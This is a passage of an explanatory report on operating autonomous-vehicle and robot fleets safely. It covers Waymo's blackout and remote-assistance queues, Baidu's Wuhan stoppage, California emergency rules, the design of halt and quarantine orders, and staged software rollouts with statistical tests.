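Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He warned that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake.

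Waymo replied that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. It later told the CPUC that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. At the March hearing, though, it apologized for the disruption.

Waymo's own timeline largely supports Koopman. The company waited 55 minutes after requests surged before it suspended rides, and a citywide blackout is foreseeable. His rule would be hard to apply literally, because a few slow answers are routine and an operator cannot shut down a city's service for each one. The rule needs a threshold, and Waymo apparently had no suitable alarm for the surge. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals.

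Waymo also changed the software so that it can mark a region as having a power outage. Cars there receive this information and send fewer requests to confirm what to do at dark signals. The company told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by priority. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

### How a queue for remote help builds up

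Suppose 800 cars each need help after every 6 minutes of driving, and 40 assistants each take 1 minute per request. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If no car had to wait, each would need help every 7 minutes, and the fleet would send 800 / 7 ≈ 114 requests a minute. That is nearly three times what the assistants can answer, so the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 40 requests a minute.

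From then on, it takes 800 / 40 = 20 minutes to help every car once. Each car drives for 6 of those minutes and stands still for 14, waiting for 13 and receiving help for 1. At any moment, 800 × 14 / 20 = 560 cars are standing still.

In general, for N cars, A assistants, S minutes per request and D minutes of driving between requests, the length of a full cycle is

C = D + S or N × S / A, whichever is longer

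and each car stands still for C − D minutes per cycle. The table shows what happens when the operator changes one or two of these numbers.

| Situation | Full cycle | Time standing per cycle | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 40 assistants, help needed after 6 minutes | 20 min | 14 min | 560 |
| 80 assistants | 10 min | 4 min | 320 |
| Help needed after 12 minutes | 20 min | 8 min | 320 |
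| 400 cars | 10 min | 4 min | 160 |
| 80 assistants, help needed after 12 minutes | 13 min | 1 min | 62 |

Either doubling the staff or halving the frequency of requests still leaves 320 cars standing, but doing both eliminates the queue. To eliminate it with a single change, the operator would need 115 assistants, cars that drive for 19 minutes between requests, or a fleet of no more than 280 cars. Real requests arrive unevenly, so the operator would need some margin beyond these figures.

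An operator can rarely find 75 more trained assistants during a blackout, and software that asks for less help has to be ready beforehand. The easiest measure to take on the day is to get cars off the road, but this works only if it starts early. If all 800 cars are driving when the trouble begins and they request help at random times, about 350 are standing still after six minutes and more than 500 after 15 minutes. By then, most of the cars the operator wants to park are already waiting for help. With 560 in the queue, the assistants need 14 minutes to answer each car once, even if none needs help again on the way to the kerb.

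The example is much more severe than the real blackout, producing 2,400 long stops an hour, whereas Waymo recorded 1,593 in eleven hours. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It then had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities, or roughly 36 per assistant, which is workable only if cars seldom need help.

The order in which staff answer requests can also affect how long vehicles are stuck. Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests strictly in order of arrival may clear a car to proceed while another is still stopped in front of it. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

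Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favour additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The queue example supports this idea, because the same staff that copes easily with 280 cars is overwhelmed by 800 equally reliable ones.

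### The flood pause of November 2026

Waymo acted earlier when a storm hit the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before pausing the whole service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). During the blackout, it recalled some cars before suspending rides, but only because its depots had lost power.

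Some cars still got stuck. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that a Waymo car stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The car did stop for the water, unlike the one that had driven into a flooded road and led to a recall that spring. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

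After an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times, one passenger could no longer reach customer support. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck and how many people need help at once, but it does not make any one car better at finding a way through a flooded city. It is hard to judge how much the reduction helped without knowing how many cars Waymo had withdrawn.

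ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of the forecast for the next storm, rather than waiting for flooding. Such a pause deprives people of transport, but city officials were already asking residents to avoid nonessential travel. A blackout comes without such warning, so an operator also has to be able to reduce its fleet quickly.

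### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads and elevated expressways across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. They said in a statement that a system failure appeared to have left the cars unable to move and that nobody was hurt. They were still investigating at the time.

A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police statement did not give the scale of the outage.

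TechNode reported that some cars stopped in fast lanes with hazard lights flashing, and that other vehicles hit several of them from behind. In-car emergency buttons failed and customer hotlines were busy. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, freeing all the passengers by the early hours of the morning, and towed the cars away.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the passing traffic. After about half an hour, an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

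#### The unconfirmed cause

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost their connection to Baidu's backend system and that a driving software failure was less likely. An unnamed industry insider suggested that the cars had met something unexpected, run a safety self-check and stopped as a precaution. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presented the lost cloud connection as the established cause but cited no official finding.

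The lost connection is a plausible cause, but it remains an inference. It would explain why so many cars stopped at once, and it fits both the automated message and the car that moved once the emergency system responded. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

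If the cars did lose their connection, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have reached them. The cars would have needed to find a safe place to stop without help. Zhu argued that they should have been able to pull over. The June 2026 draft of China's mandatory standard for automated driving similarly requires the onboard system to handle the situation alone when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

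#### When service resumed

Early reports conflicted on whether the service was running. An Apollo Go customer service agent told Wang's news outlet that operations had resumed, but customer service also confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. China also froze new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. In July, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks.

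Passengers could book rides again in three districts by 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The restart covered only simpler suburban roads outside the busy centre. FintecDaily reported in September that rides were working normally in one of the districts, but customers in another waited a long time without getting a car.

### What operators in California must report

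The immobilization reports that the California DMV introduced in April 2026 are compulsory for companies with either a testing or a deployment permit. They cover only driverless cars stuck in an active lane of a public road until someone retrieves them or a human drives them, on the spot or remotely. According to the California State Assembly briefing, each report must state:

- the road's speed limit
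- how many minutes the car stood before a human drove it
- what the company tried before that
- whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or first responder, or interfered with an emergency scene
- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether several of the manufacturer's cars were immobilized at the same time

These reports would have included much of the information Waymo declined to give the San Francisco hearing, but only for a small share of the stops. At most 63 of the 1,593 stoppage events ended with a manual retrieval, and the definition of an immobilization excludes any in which the car was already out of traffic. It also excludes cases where a car blocks an ambulance for half an hour and then drives on after advice from a remote assistant.

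The CPUC's measure does include such stops, since it covers any stop of two minutes or more in which the car needs outside help. But Waymo claims that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the CPUC is confidential, and San Francisco cannot see where the stops happened or how long they lasted. The city has asked the CPUC to reject such confidentiality claims. It also wants operators to write emergency plans that fit the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies.

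## How a halt or quarantine order reaches every machine

After an operator decides to halt a fleet, the order must reach every machine, including cars in tunnels and robots that are switched off. Each machine must check that the order is genuine and then stop in a way that suits where it is and what it is doing.

### From the control room to the machine

A robotaxi company can let the shift supervisor in its control room issue a halt or quarantine order. For robots that a manufacturer has sold, the contract has to specify whether the manufacturer, the owner or either may stop the machines. The manufacturer knows the software best, but only the owner's factory staff know when an arm is holding a part inside a hot press.

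The next step is to choose which machines to stop. For a software fault, the order goes to the machines running the faulty version. For a bad sensor, it goes to the machines that contain it, and for a flood, to those in or near the water. Staff can single out one oddly behaving robot by its serial number.

The operator's records may be wrong, for example because a mechanic replaced a sensor without logging it, so it is often safer to send the order to the whole fleet with a condition attached, such as "version 5.2 only", and have each machine check the condition against its own software and parts. An order that applies to a particular area has to go to the whole fleet too, because a car outside the area now may drive into it ten minutes later.

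The control system signs the order with a secret key, and each machine checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so an attacker who extracts it from a stolen robot cannot use it to command the others.

The order usually travels over a mobile phone network or a factory's wireless network. The machine checks that the signature is valid, that the sender may give this kind of order and that the order applies to it. It also checks a sequence number and an expiry time. Without these last two checks, an attacker could record a genuine "resume work" message and send it again during the next halt.

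The machine should report back when it receives the order and again when it has stopped. Only the second report shows that the halt worked, and staff can check it against the machine's position data. If 1% of Waymo's 4,488 cars were out of contact, about 45 would miss the first transmission. So the control system has to keep sending the order, and staff have to look for any machine that does not confirm. A robot that has been switched off for a month should fetch all current orders before it moves again.

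### Permissions that expire

A halt command works only if it reaches the machine. Alternatively, each machine can be allowed to work only while it holds a valid permission, which the operator's servers renew at intervals. To halt the fleet, the operator stops renewing the permissions. The Siemens humanoid cell used a local version of this, in which the robot stood still if valid safety messages stopped arriving.

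If a permission lasts for a time L and the servers renew it every R, each machine has between L − R and L left when renewals end. Every machine's permission therefore expires within L, even if nobody can contact the machine. But a network outage has the same effect as a deliberate halt. An outage shorter than L − R stops no machines, and one longer than L stops them all.

| Permission lasts (L) | Renewed every (R) | Outage that stops no machines | Longest a machine can work after renewals end |
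|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 seconds | Up to 25 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | Up to 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | Up to 23 hours | 24 hours |

A car with a 30-second permission could stop in a long tunnel because it can't connect to renew it, but a 24-hour permission could let a dangerous car drive for the rest of the day. Short permissions would also make every car depend on its connection, and a lost connection is the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

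Operators can reduce this risk by running two independent renewal servers and by letting a car finish its trip and park when its permission expires. They can also vary the expiry times so that the cars do not all look for parking at once. Each machine has to time its permission with its own clock and discard the permission at every restart, because otherwise switching the machine off and on would extend its working time.

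The two designs work well together because a halt command quickly stops the machines that are in contact, and the rest stop when their several-hour permission expires.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 deployment rules, bars a manufacturer from letting a car that a customer owns or leases drive itself on public roads until the car has the latest validated and released updates. To comply, the manufacturer needs some way to withhold permission from a car without those updates, even if the car has been offline. For driverless cars, the manufacturer must also monitor the connection continuously over a redundant network, but the rules do not limit how long a car may drive without a connection.

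### Graded orders

An immediate stop is the right order only for the most serious faults. Milder orders cause less disruption, so an operator can give them before anyone knows the cause of the fault.

| Order | What the machine does | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no new work | Finishes its current job and waits | A minor fault that nobody has explained yet |
| Finish and park | Finishes its job and goes to a depot or parking place | A fault that requires an inspection |
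| Avoid an area | Leaves the area or plans a route around it | A fire, a flood or a power cut |
| Limit speed | Keeps working, but more slowly | Weak brakes or reduced visibility |
| Stop now | Makes the quickest stop that is safe where it is | A fault likely to injure someone within minutes |

Whether cars should park first or stop immediately depends on how dangerous the fault is while they drive to a parking place. Suppose a fault causes one crash in every 100,000 hours of driving, and 1,000 cars each need 20 minutes to finish their trips and park. Together they drive for another 333 hours, so the chance of a crash is about 1 in 300. Stopping 1,000 cars in traffic would probably be more dangerous. If the fault caused a crash every 100 hours, they would have about three crashes in that time, and the cars should stop at once.

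Remote staff sometimes need to keep a car from choosing where it stops. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the testing rules, requires that remote assistants be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there. In the Cruise collision, such a command would have helped only if someone had sent it before the car moved again and dragged the pedestrian.

### Operational and network quarantine

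*Operational quarantine* limits where and when machines work. In November 2026, for example, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Quarantined machines stay connected, so the operator can tighten or relax the limits. The machine's own software enforces those limits, so quarantine does not work if an attacker controls the machine.

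*Network quarantine* isolates a machine that someone may have compromised. The operator revokes the digital credential that identifies the machine, so that the operator's servers and other machines reject its messages. The operator also restricts the machine to connecting with a single repair server. Each machine needs its own credential, because revoking one shared by the whole fleet would cut off every machine.

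A car that loses its connection mid-trip can no longer receive remote help or a halt order, so the operator should normally bring a car to a safe state before isolating it. If the machine ignores orders or is attacking others, the operator has to isolate it immediately and send someone to stop it by hand.

The local stop must keep working throughout, so the emergency button and light curtain should connect to a safety controller that needs neither a network nor a credential. An attacker who controls the main computer could make it ignore an expired permission, so it is safer for the safety controller to check the permission and cut motor power itself. However, cutting power would make a walking robot fall.

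#### The Unitree disclosure

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in several walking robots made by Unitree, including the G1 humanoid that the Siemens group used. It affected the Bluetooth connection that owners used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Someone nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots within radio range without further human help. The researchers did not report an actual outbreak.

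They say they had contacted Unitree months earlier and that the company stopped replying. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

The robots could infect one another directly over Bluetooth, so revoking internet credentials would not have stopped this kind of spread. Owners would have had to switch the robots off, disable their Bluetooth or move them out of range of each other. Unitree sells its robots, so it could not simply call them all back to a depot.

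### Protecting the halt order from attackers

A serious objection to building a halt system is that an attacker who gained control of it could stop every robotaxi in a city at once, which might do more harm than most software faults. But operators already send their machines software updates, and an attacker who can install software can stop the fleet without a halt command. Leaving the command out would therefore remove only part of the risk, and operators would lose a useful safeguard.

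One defence is to split the authority, so that a single supervisor might be able to stop one car or one district, but halting the whole fleet takes two people with separate keys. This can delay a genuine emergency stop if one of them is unavailable. If each keyholder independently has an 80% chance of responding within a minute, the chance that both respond in time is 64%. With five keyholders, any two of whom can order the halt, the chance that enough respond rises to 99.3%.

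Operators can also limit how many machines stop per minute, which gives staff time to notice and cancel a false order. But with a limit of 200 cars a minute, a genuine halt of Waymo's 4,488 cars would take more than 22 minutes. A better rule would apply the limit only to the "stop now" order and let the operator tell the whole fleet at once to accept no new work.

Safety limits inside each machine reduce the harm from a false order that gets through. For example, a car ordered to stop on a railway crossing can keep driving until it reaches a safe place to pull over. It should also be easier for remote orders to tighten a machine's limits than to loosen them. These precautions make crashes less likely, but hundreds of safely stopped cars could still block a city's streets.

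An attacker can stop machines that rely on expiring permissions by blocking the renewals, without forging anything. Blocking a halt command keeps machines running, so the better of the two designs depends partly on whether an unwanted stop or a failed stop would be more dangerous.

California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". The certification does not specify how many people must approve a fleet-wide stop.

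### California's emergency rules

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has let dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send companies an *emergency geofencing message*, which directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the sender can use any commonly available means of communication and identify the area by its address, intersection or coordinates. The law followed incidents in which robotaxis impeded firefighters at several scenes in San Francisco and drove into crime scenes, according to a California State Assembly (2024) press release.

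The DMV wrote the law's requirements into its permit rules. Both leave some important points open.

| Subject | What the company must provide | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | How soon they must get the car out of the way |
| Voice link at the car | Responders reach such staff within 30 seconds | What backup the link needs |
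| Emergency area | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | When the last car must be out |
| Remote control | Staff can immobilize the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs | How quickly they must do so |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters can use it, with training from the company | Whether a car must have one |

The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the cars may take longer to leave. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in two minutes, so it could enter the area from a mile away before the company had to act. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must exit and no others may enter. A violation can lead to a restricted or suspended permit.

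The law does not specify how a company should verify that a message came from a real official, and it sets no maximum size for the area. A forged message covering all of San Francisco could have much the same effect as a fleet-wide halt. Officials who want to use the system first notify the company, which has 30 business days to give them the information they need to start. The two sides could use that time to agree on a way to verify messages.

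#### When an emergency area reopens

An early draft of the California DMV's rule would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it lifted the restriction. SFMTA (2025) objected that this would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. The DMV changed the rule to match the law, so a restriction now ends after the period an official sets, unless an official extends it. This saves work after a short incident, but if a fire lasts longer than expected and nobody extends the restriction, cars may return while firefighters are still there.

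#### Overrides and warning lights

The override requirement applies only if the car already has an override system. The January draft shows that the DMV changed this wording, and an earlier version seems to have required an override system in every driverless car. If a car has no override, responders depend on remote staff or a tow truck.

Under the California DMV testing rules, each company must also publish a plan that explains to first responders how to approach the car, disconnect its power, help passengers out and move or tow it off the road. The company must review the plan at least once a year.

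The DMV dropped a proposed requirement for an external indicator showing that a car will remain stopped. The final rules require only a cabin light that shows when the automated system is on. SFMTA argued that the change makes emergency work more dangerous. The objection is reasonable, since a firefighter about to walk in front of a car needs to know whether it will move, and a phone call is a poor substitute for a visible signal.

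#### Evidence on how well the rules work

There is little public evidence of how quickly companies respond. SFMTA pointed out in 2025 that the proposed rules did not require companies to report how often they met the 30-second limit for answering calls. The adopted rules have companies certify that they can meet it, and the new reports described by the California State Assembly cover stranded cars but not answering times. Cities can time their own calls, but they cannot see when a company relayed a geofencing message to its cars.

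Waymo could probably have met the limit during the December 2025 blackout with a few more hotline staff. Dispatchers' calls averaged about five minutes that day, and most of that time was spent on hold. But faster answers would not have moved a blocked car that no crew could reach.

A newer California rule addresses that delay by penalizing companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. An ambulance could still face a long wait before the penalty applies.

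Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the DMV reviews these notices and may restrict or suspend a permit if the problem continues. The notices have no fixed penalty, according to the State Assembly. The company must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent, and police have no clear way to check that it did.

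On 8 July 2026, a week after the California rules took effect, NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The letter covered incidents across the country over several months, so it does not show how well California's rules work. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that in June an officer had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and gave companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

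In California, San Diego's city council was still calling for further safeguards on robotaxis in September (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A bill in Congress would apply similar requirements nationwide. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would set a 30-second hotline standard and require companies to obey federal geofence notices within two minutes. Each notice could last up to 72 hours, and companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties.

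## Releasing new software in stages

An update that corrects one fault can introduce another across the whole fleet overnight. In a *staged rollout*, the operator limits this risk by installing the update on a small part of the fleet first, then on larger parts if no problem appears. The new version should have passed several rounds of testing without passengers before the rollout begins.

### The steps of a release

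The table shows the usual steps for a driverless car, with examples of results that would let a release advance or bring it to a halt.

| Step | Advance if | Halt if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | The software reaches the minimum score in every group of scenarios | It crashes where the old version did not |
| Replay of logged drives | Engineers can explain every important change in behaviour | It breaks traffic rules more often than before |
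| Closed course | A real car meets its braking and steering requirements, even with injected faults | The car responds wrongly to a fault |
| Running without control of the car | It rarely disagrees with the version that is driving | It misses a pedestrian or overloads the computer |
| Small first group | The cars complete the planned mileage with no more problems than before | One serious event occurs, or minor ones become more common |
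| Wider groups | The same holds over many more miles | The same |

A replayed drive is realistic only while the new software does what the recorded car did. If the new version brakes earlier, a real driver behind would react, but the recorded driver carries on as before and may run into the simulated car. Engineers can replace the recorded traffic with simulated drivers that respond, but then the result depends on how well those drivers imitate people.

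In shadow mode, the current software drives while the new version receives the same live sensor data and computes what it would do, without controlling the vehicle. The new version's mistakes can't hurt anyone, but nobody learns how other drivers would have responded to its decisions.

#### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo combines testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. When a trained operator takes over from the software on a public road, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the operator had not. In a new area, the company first has people drive its cars, then lets the software drive with an operator on board, and finally removes the operator.

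*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge whether a software version is ready for release. For one of them, Waymo simulates conflicts created by other road users and compares the software's response with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Other criteria cover predicted collisions per million miles, compliance with traffic rules, and how often and for how long cars stop improperly or get stranded. Waymo sets the targets before it evaluates a version. The specialist responsible for each criterion reports to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board.

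The board can also set the pace of the rollout in each city, cap the fleet's mileage, and leave out a new capability such as driving in denser fog. Staff monitor the cars more closely during the rollout to see whether they perform as predicted. No criterion formally outranks the others, but single events have blocked a deployment and restricted an active one.

Favarò and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, published no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how a company should establish that it is ready to deploy.

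#### How carmakers decide to advance

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one specialist at each of nine companies, five of them carmakers. Nearly all the specialists described testing a model of the system, then its software, then its hardware and finally the whole vehicle, though teams sometimes go back a step. A tester at a Chinese carmaker described adding functions gradually over several release stages, and an engineer at a technology company in Britain described staggered release phases with mileage targets.

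The decision to advance rested on requirements, measurements and engineering judgement. Time and money also limited testing at two of the carmakers. An analyst at another carmaker checked whether the car's behaviour stayed consistent as it covered more miles, but found it hard to say how many miles were enough. Some failures were intermittent, and engineers could not reproduce them. The researchers recruited seven of the nine specialists through their own contacts, so the interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

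### How many miles it takes to find a fault

Statistics can partly answer the analyst's question. If a fault appears at an average rate r per mile, and each appearance is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in m miles is

1 − e<sup>−rm</sup>

Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and a new fault appears on average once per 100,000 miles. The chance of not seeing the fault in m miles is e<sup>−rm</sup>, where r is the average number of faults per mile. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, e<sup>−rm</sup> must fall to 0.05, so rm must be about 3 and the cars must drive about 300,000 miles in total.

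| Cars with the update | Miles per day | Time for a 95% chance | Events per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1%) | 6,000 | 50 days | 0.06 |
| 400 (10%) | 60,000 | 5 days | 0.6 |
| 4,000 (100%) | 600,000 | Half a day | 6 |

A fault will appear a hundred times sooner if the update goes to all 4,000 cars instead of 1% of them, but it will also cause about six events a day. If engineers recognize the fault the first time it appears, it has happened once in either case. Staging limits the harm after that, while staff investigate and withdraw the update. If this takes two days, the full fleet will have about 12 more events, compared with an average of 0.12 in the 40-car group, which will probably have none.

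Few operators would wait 50 days at every release. They could instead run the update on 1% of the cars for five days and then on 10% for another five. Over those 330,000 miles, they would have a 96% chance of finding the fault before updating the other cars. The first five days cover only 30,000 miles and give a 26% chance, so they are mainly useful for catching more frequent faults. A fault that appears every 1,000 miles would show up about six times a day in the first 40 cars, compared with 600 times a day in the whole fleet.

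The same formula shows that a clean record can't rule out rare faults. After 300,000 miles without an event, a fault rate of one per 100,000 miles is still just compatible with the data at the 95% level. Cruise estimated that the collision-response defect behind its 2023 recall might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, all 4,000 cars would have to drive for 50 days for a 95% chance that the defect would recur. An operator has to look for such defects in simulation and design reviews instead.

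Private cars cover fewer miles. If each is driven 30 miles a day, a carmaker would need 1,000 cars for ten days to reach 300,000 miles. The carmaker may also depend on owners to install the update and report problems.

### Checking the data every day

Some faulty updates only make familiar events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help, more common. Staff then have to decide whether a bad week is due to the update or to chance. An ordinary significance test might have a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if they look at the data once, at a time they chose beforehand. If they look ten times as the data accumulate and halt at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%. Testing only once, at the end, avoids this but leaves a bad update on the road for longer.

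*Sequential tests* allow repeated looks at the data as it arrives. Internet companies use them in *canary tests*, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users receives a new version first. If the new version produces more errors than the previous one, the company halts the release and goes back to the previous version. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) cites Netflix as a company that has used sequential tests for releases.

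A simple sequential test compares two possible rates. Suppose the old software brakes hard once per 10,000 miles, and the operator wants to know whether the new version does so three times as often. After n hard-braking events in m miles, the data are

3<sup>n</sup> × e<sup>−0.0002m</sup>

times as likely under the tripled rate as under the old one. The operator halts the release if this ratio ever reaches 20. If the new version brakes hard no more often than the old one, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check.

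The 40 cars drive 12,000 miles in two days. Over that distance, the old software would brake hard about 1.2 times. If the new version has braked hard four times, the ratio is about 7 and the rollout continues. A fifth event would raise the ratio to 22, and the operator would halt the rollout. If the rate of hard braking really has tripled, the test takes four or five days on average to detect the increase.

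This version of the test assumes that the old rate is known and constant, but rain or a public holiday can change how often any car brakes hard. It is better to leave randomly chosen cars on the old version and compare them with the updated cars over the same days. If the updated cars drive 10% of the miles and the update is harmless, they should produce about 10% of the events in any weather. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for event counts in this kind of experiment.

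Adjusting for known differences between the groups can shorten the test further, as *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* showed with data from a streaming service. A robotaxi operator could adjust for city, road type and time of day. But an operator has far fewer cars than a streaming service has devices, and faulty software in a car can injure people. A single serious crash should halt a rollout without waiting for a statistical test.

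### Faults that a first group misses

The formula also holds only if the first group drives in the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. If a fault appears only on flooded roads, 40 cars in dry weather will not reveal it, however far they drive. The operator can spread the first group across all its cities, test the update on recorded drives from earlier storms, or keep the update out of wet weather until a few supervised cars have tried it there.

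Favarò and colleagues give the related example of two cities with the same rainfall limit. One city may get more rain within that limit, so the same mileage can carry a different risk in each. Waymo accounts for such differences when it divides the permitted mileage among cities.

Some problems depend on the number of cars. If an update made cars send more requests for remote help at dark traffic signals, 40 cars would hardly add to the staff's workload, but 4,000 could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco. The operator could measure the higher request rate in the first group, but would then have to calculate the effect on the whole fleet.

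A staged release can also miss a fault that is triggered by a date. If an update contains a security certificate that expires in six months, every group of cars will run normally until then, and all the cars may lose their connection on the same day.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air update for its Uconnect infotainment system. They soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to Cars.com's *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. A week later FCA US, the Stellantis subsidiary that makes Jeeps, filed a recall of 24,238 vehicles.

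FCA US described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update could cause incomplete communication between the telematics module, which connects the car to the company's network, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset, and if that happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries.

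FCA US's safety compliance office opened an investigation on Tuesday 14 October, after a US holiday weekend. On the same day, NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints, and Canada's transport department reported seven. The company had its own customer and field reports dating back to 10 October.

To prevent further power losses, FCA US updated what it called the "backend policy". The term usually refers to settings on a company's servers, which would explain how FCA US could act without calling cars into a workshop. The company did not explain or date this change in the recall report. WardsAuto described it as a temporary fix while the final remedy was in development. FCA US identified the affected cars from its records of which vehicles had received the software update.

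FCA US did not state in the report whether it had released the update in stages. A small first group would probably have exposed the fault. NHTSA received roughly one complaint for every 120 recalled cars within four days. At that rate, a 1% group of 242 cars would have produced about two complaints, with an 86% chance of at least one. The true chance may have been lower, because some owners may have complained only after reading about other cases online. But the company could also have checked the first group for processor resets without waiting for complaints.

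The case also shows that an update's name is a poor guide to its risk. Tests of the screen, maps and radio might not have revealed that the hybrid processor could reset while the car was moving.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to check for side effects like these before they release an update. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles, but not factory or household robots. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern the release of the Jeep update there.

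A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has a working system for managing updates, and it must be able to identify the software in each vehicle type. An identifier called an RXSWIN represents the software relevant to a particular approval, according to the software company itemis. In an example from the testing company UL, the identifier for a steering system begins with "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, and continues with a software version number. The manufacturer must know which software versions each identifier covers and assess whether an update affects the approval.

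Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must check that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it. This check matters when cars of the same model contain different sensors, or when some owners have skipped earlier updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record:

- its purpose
- which systems or functions it may affect
- whether it affects any requirement on which an approval depends
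- how, and under what conditions, the vehicle can install it
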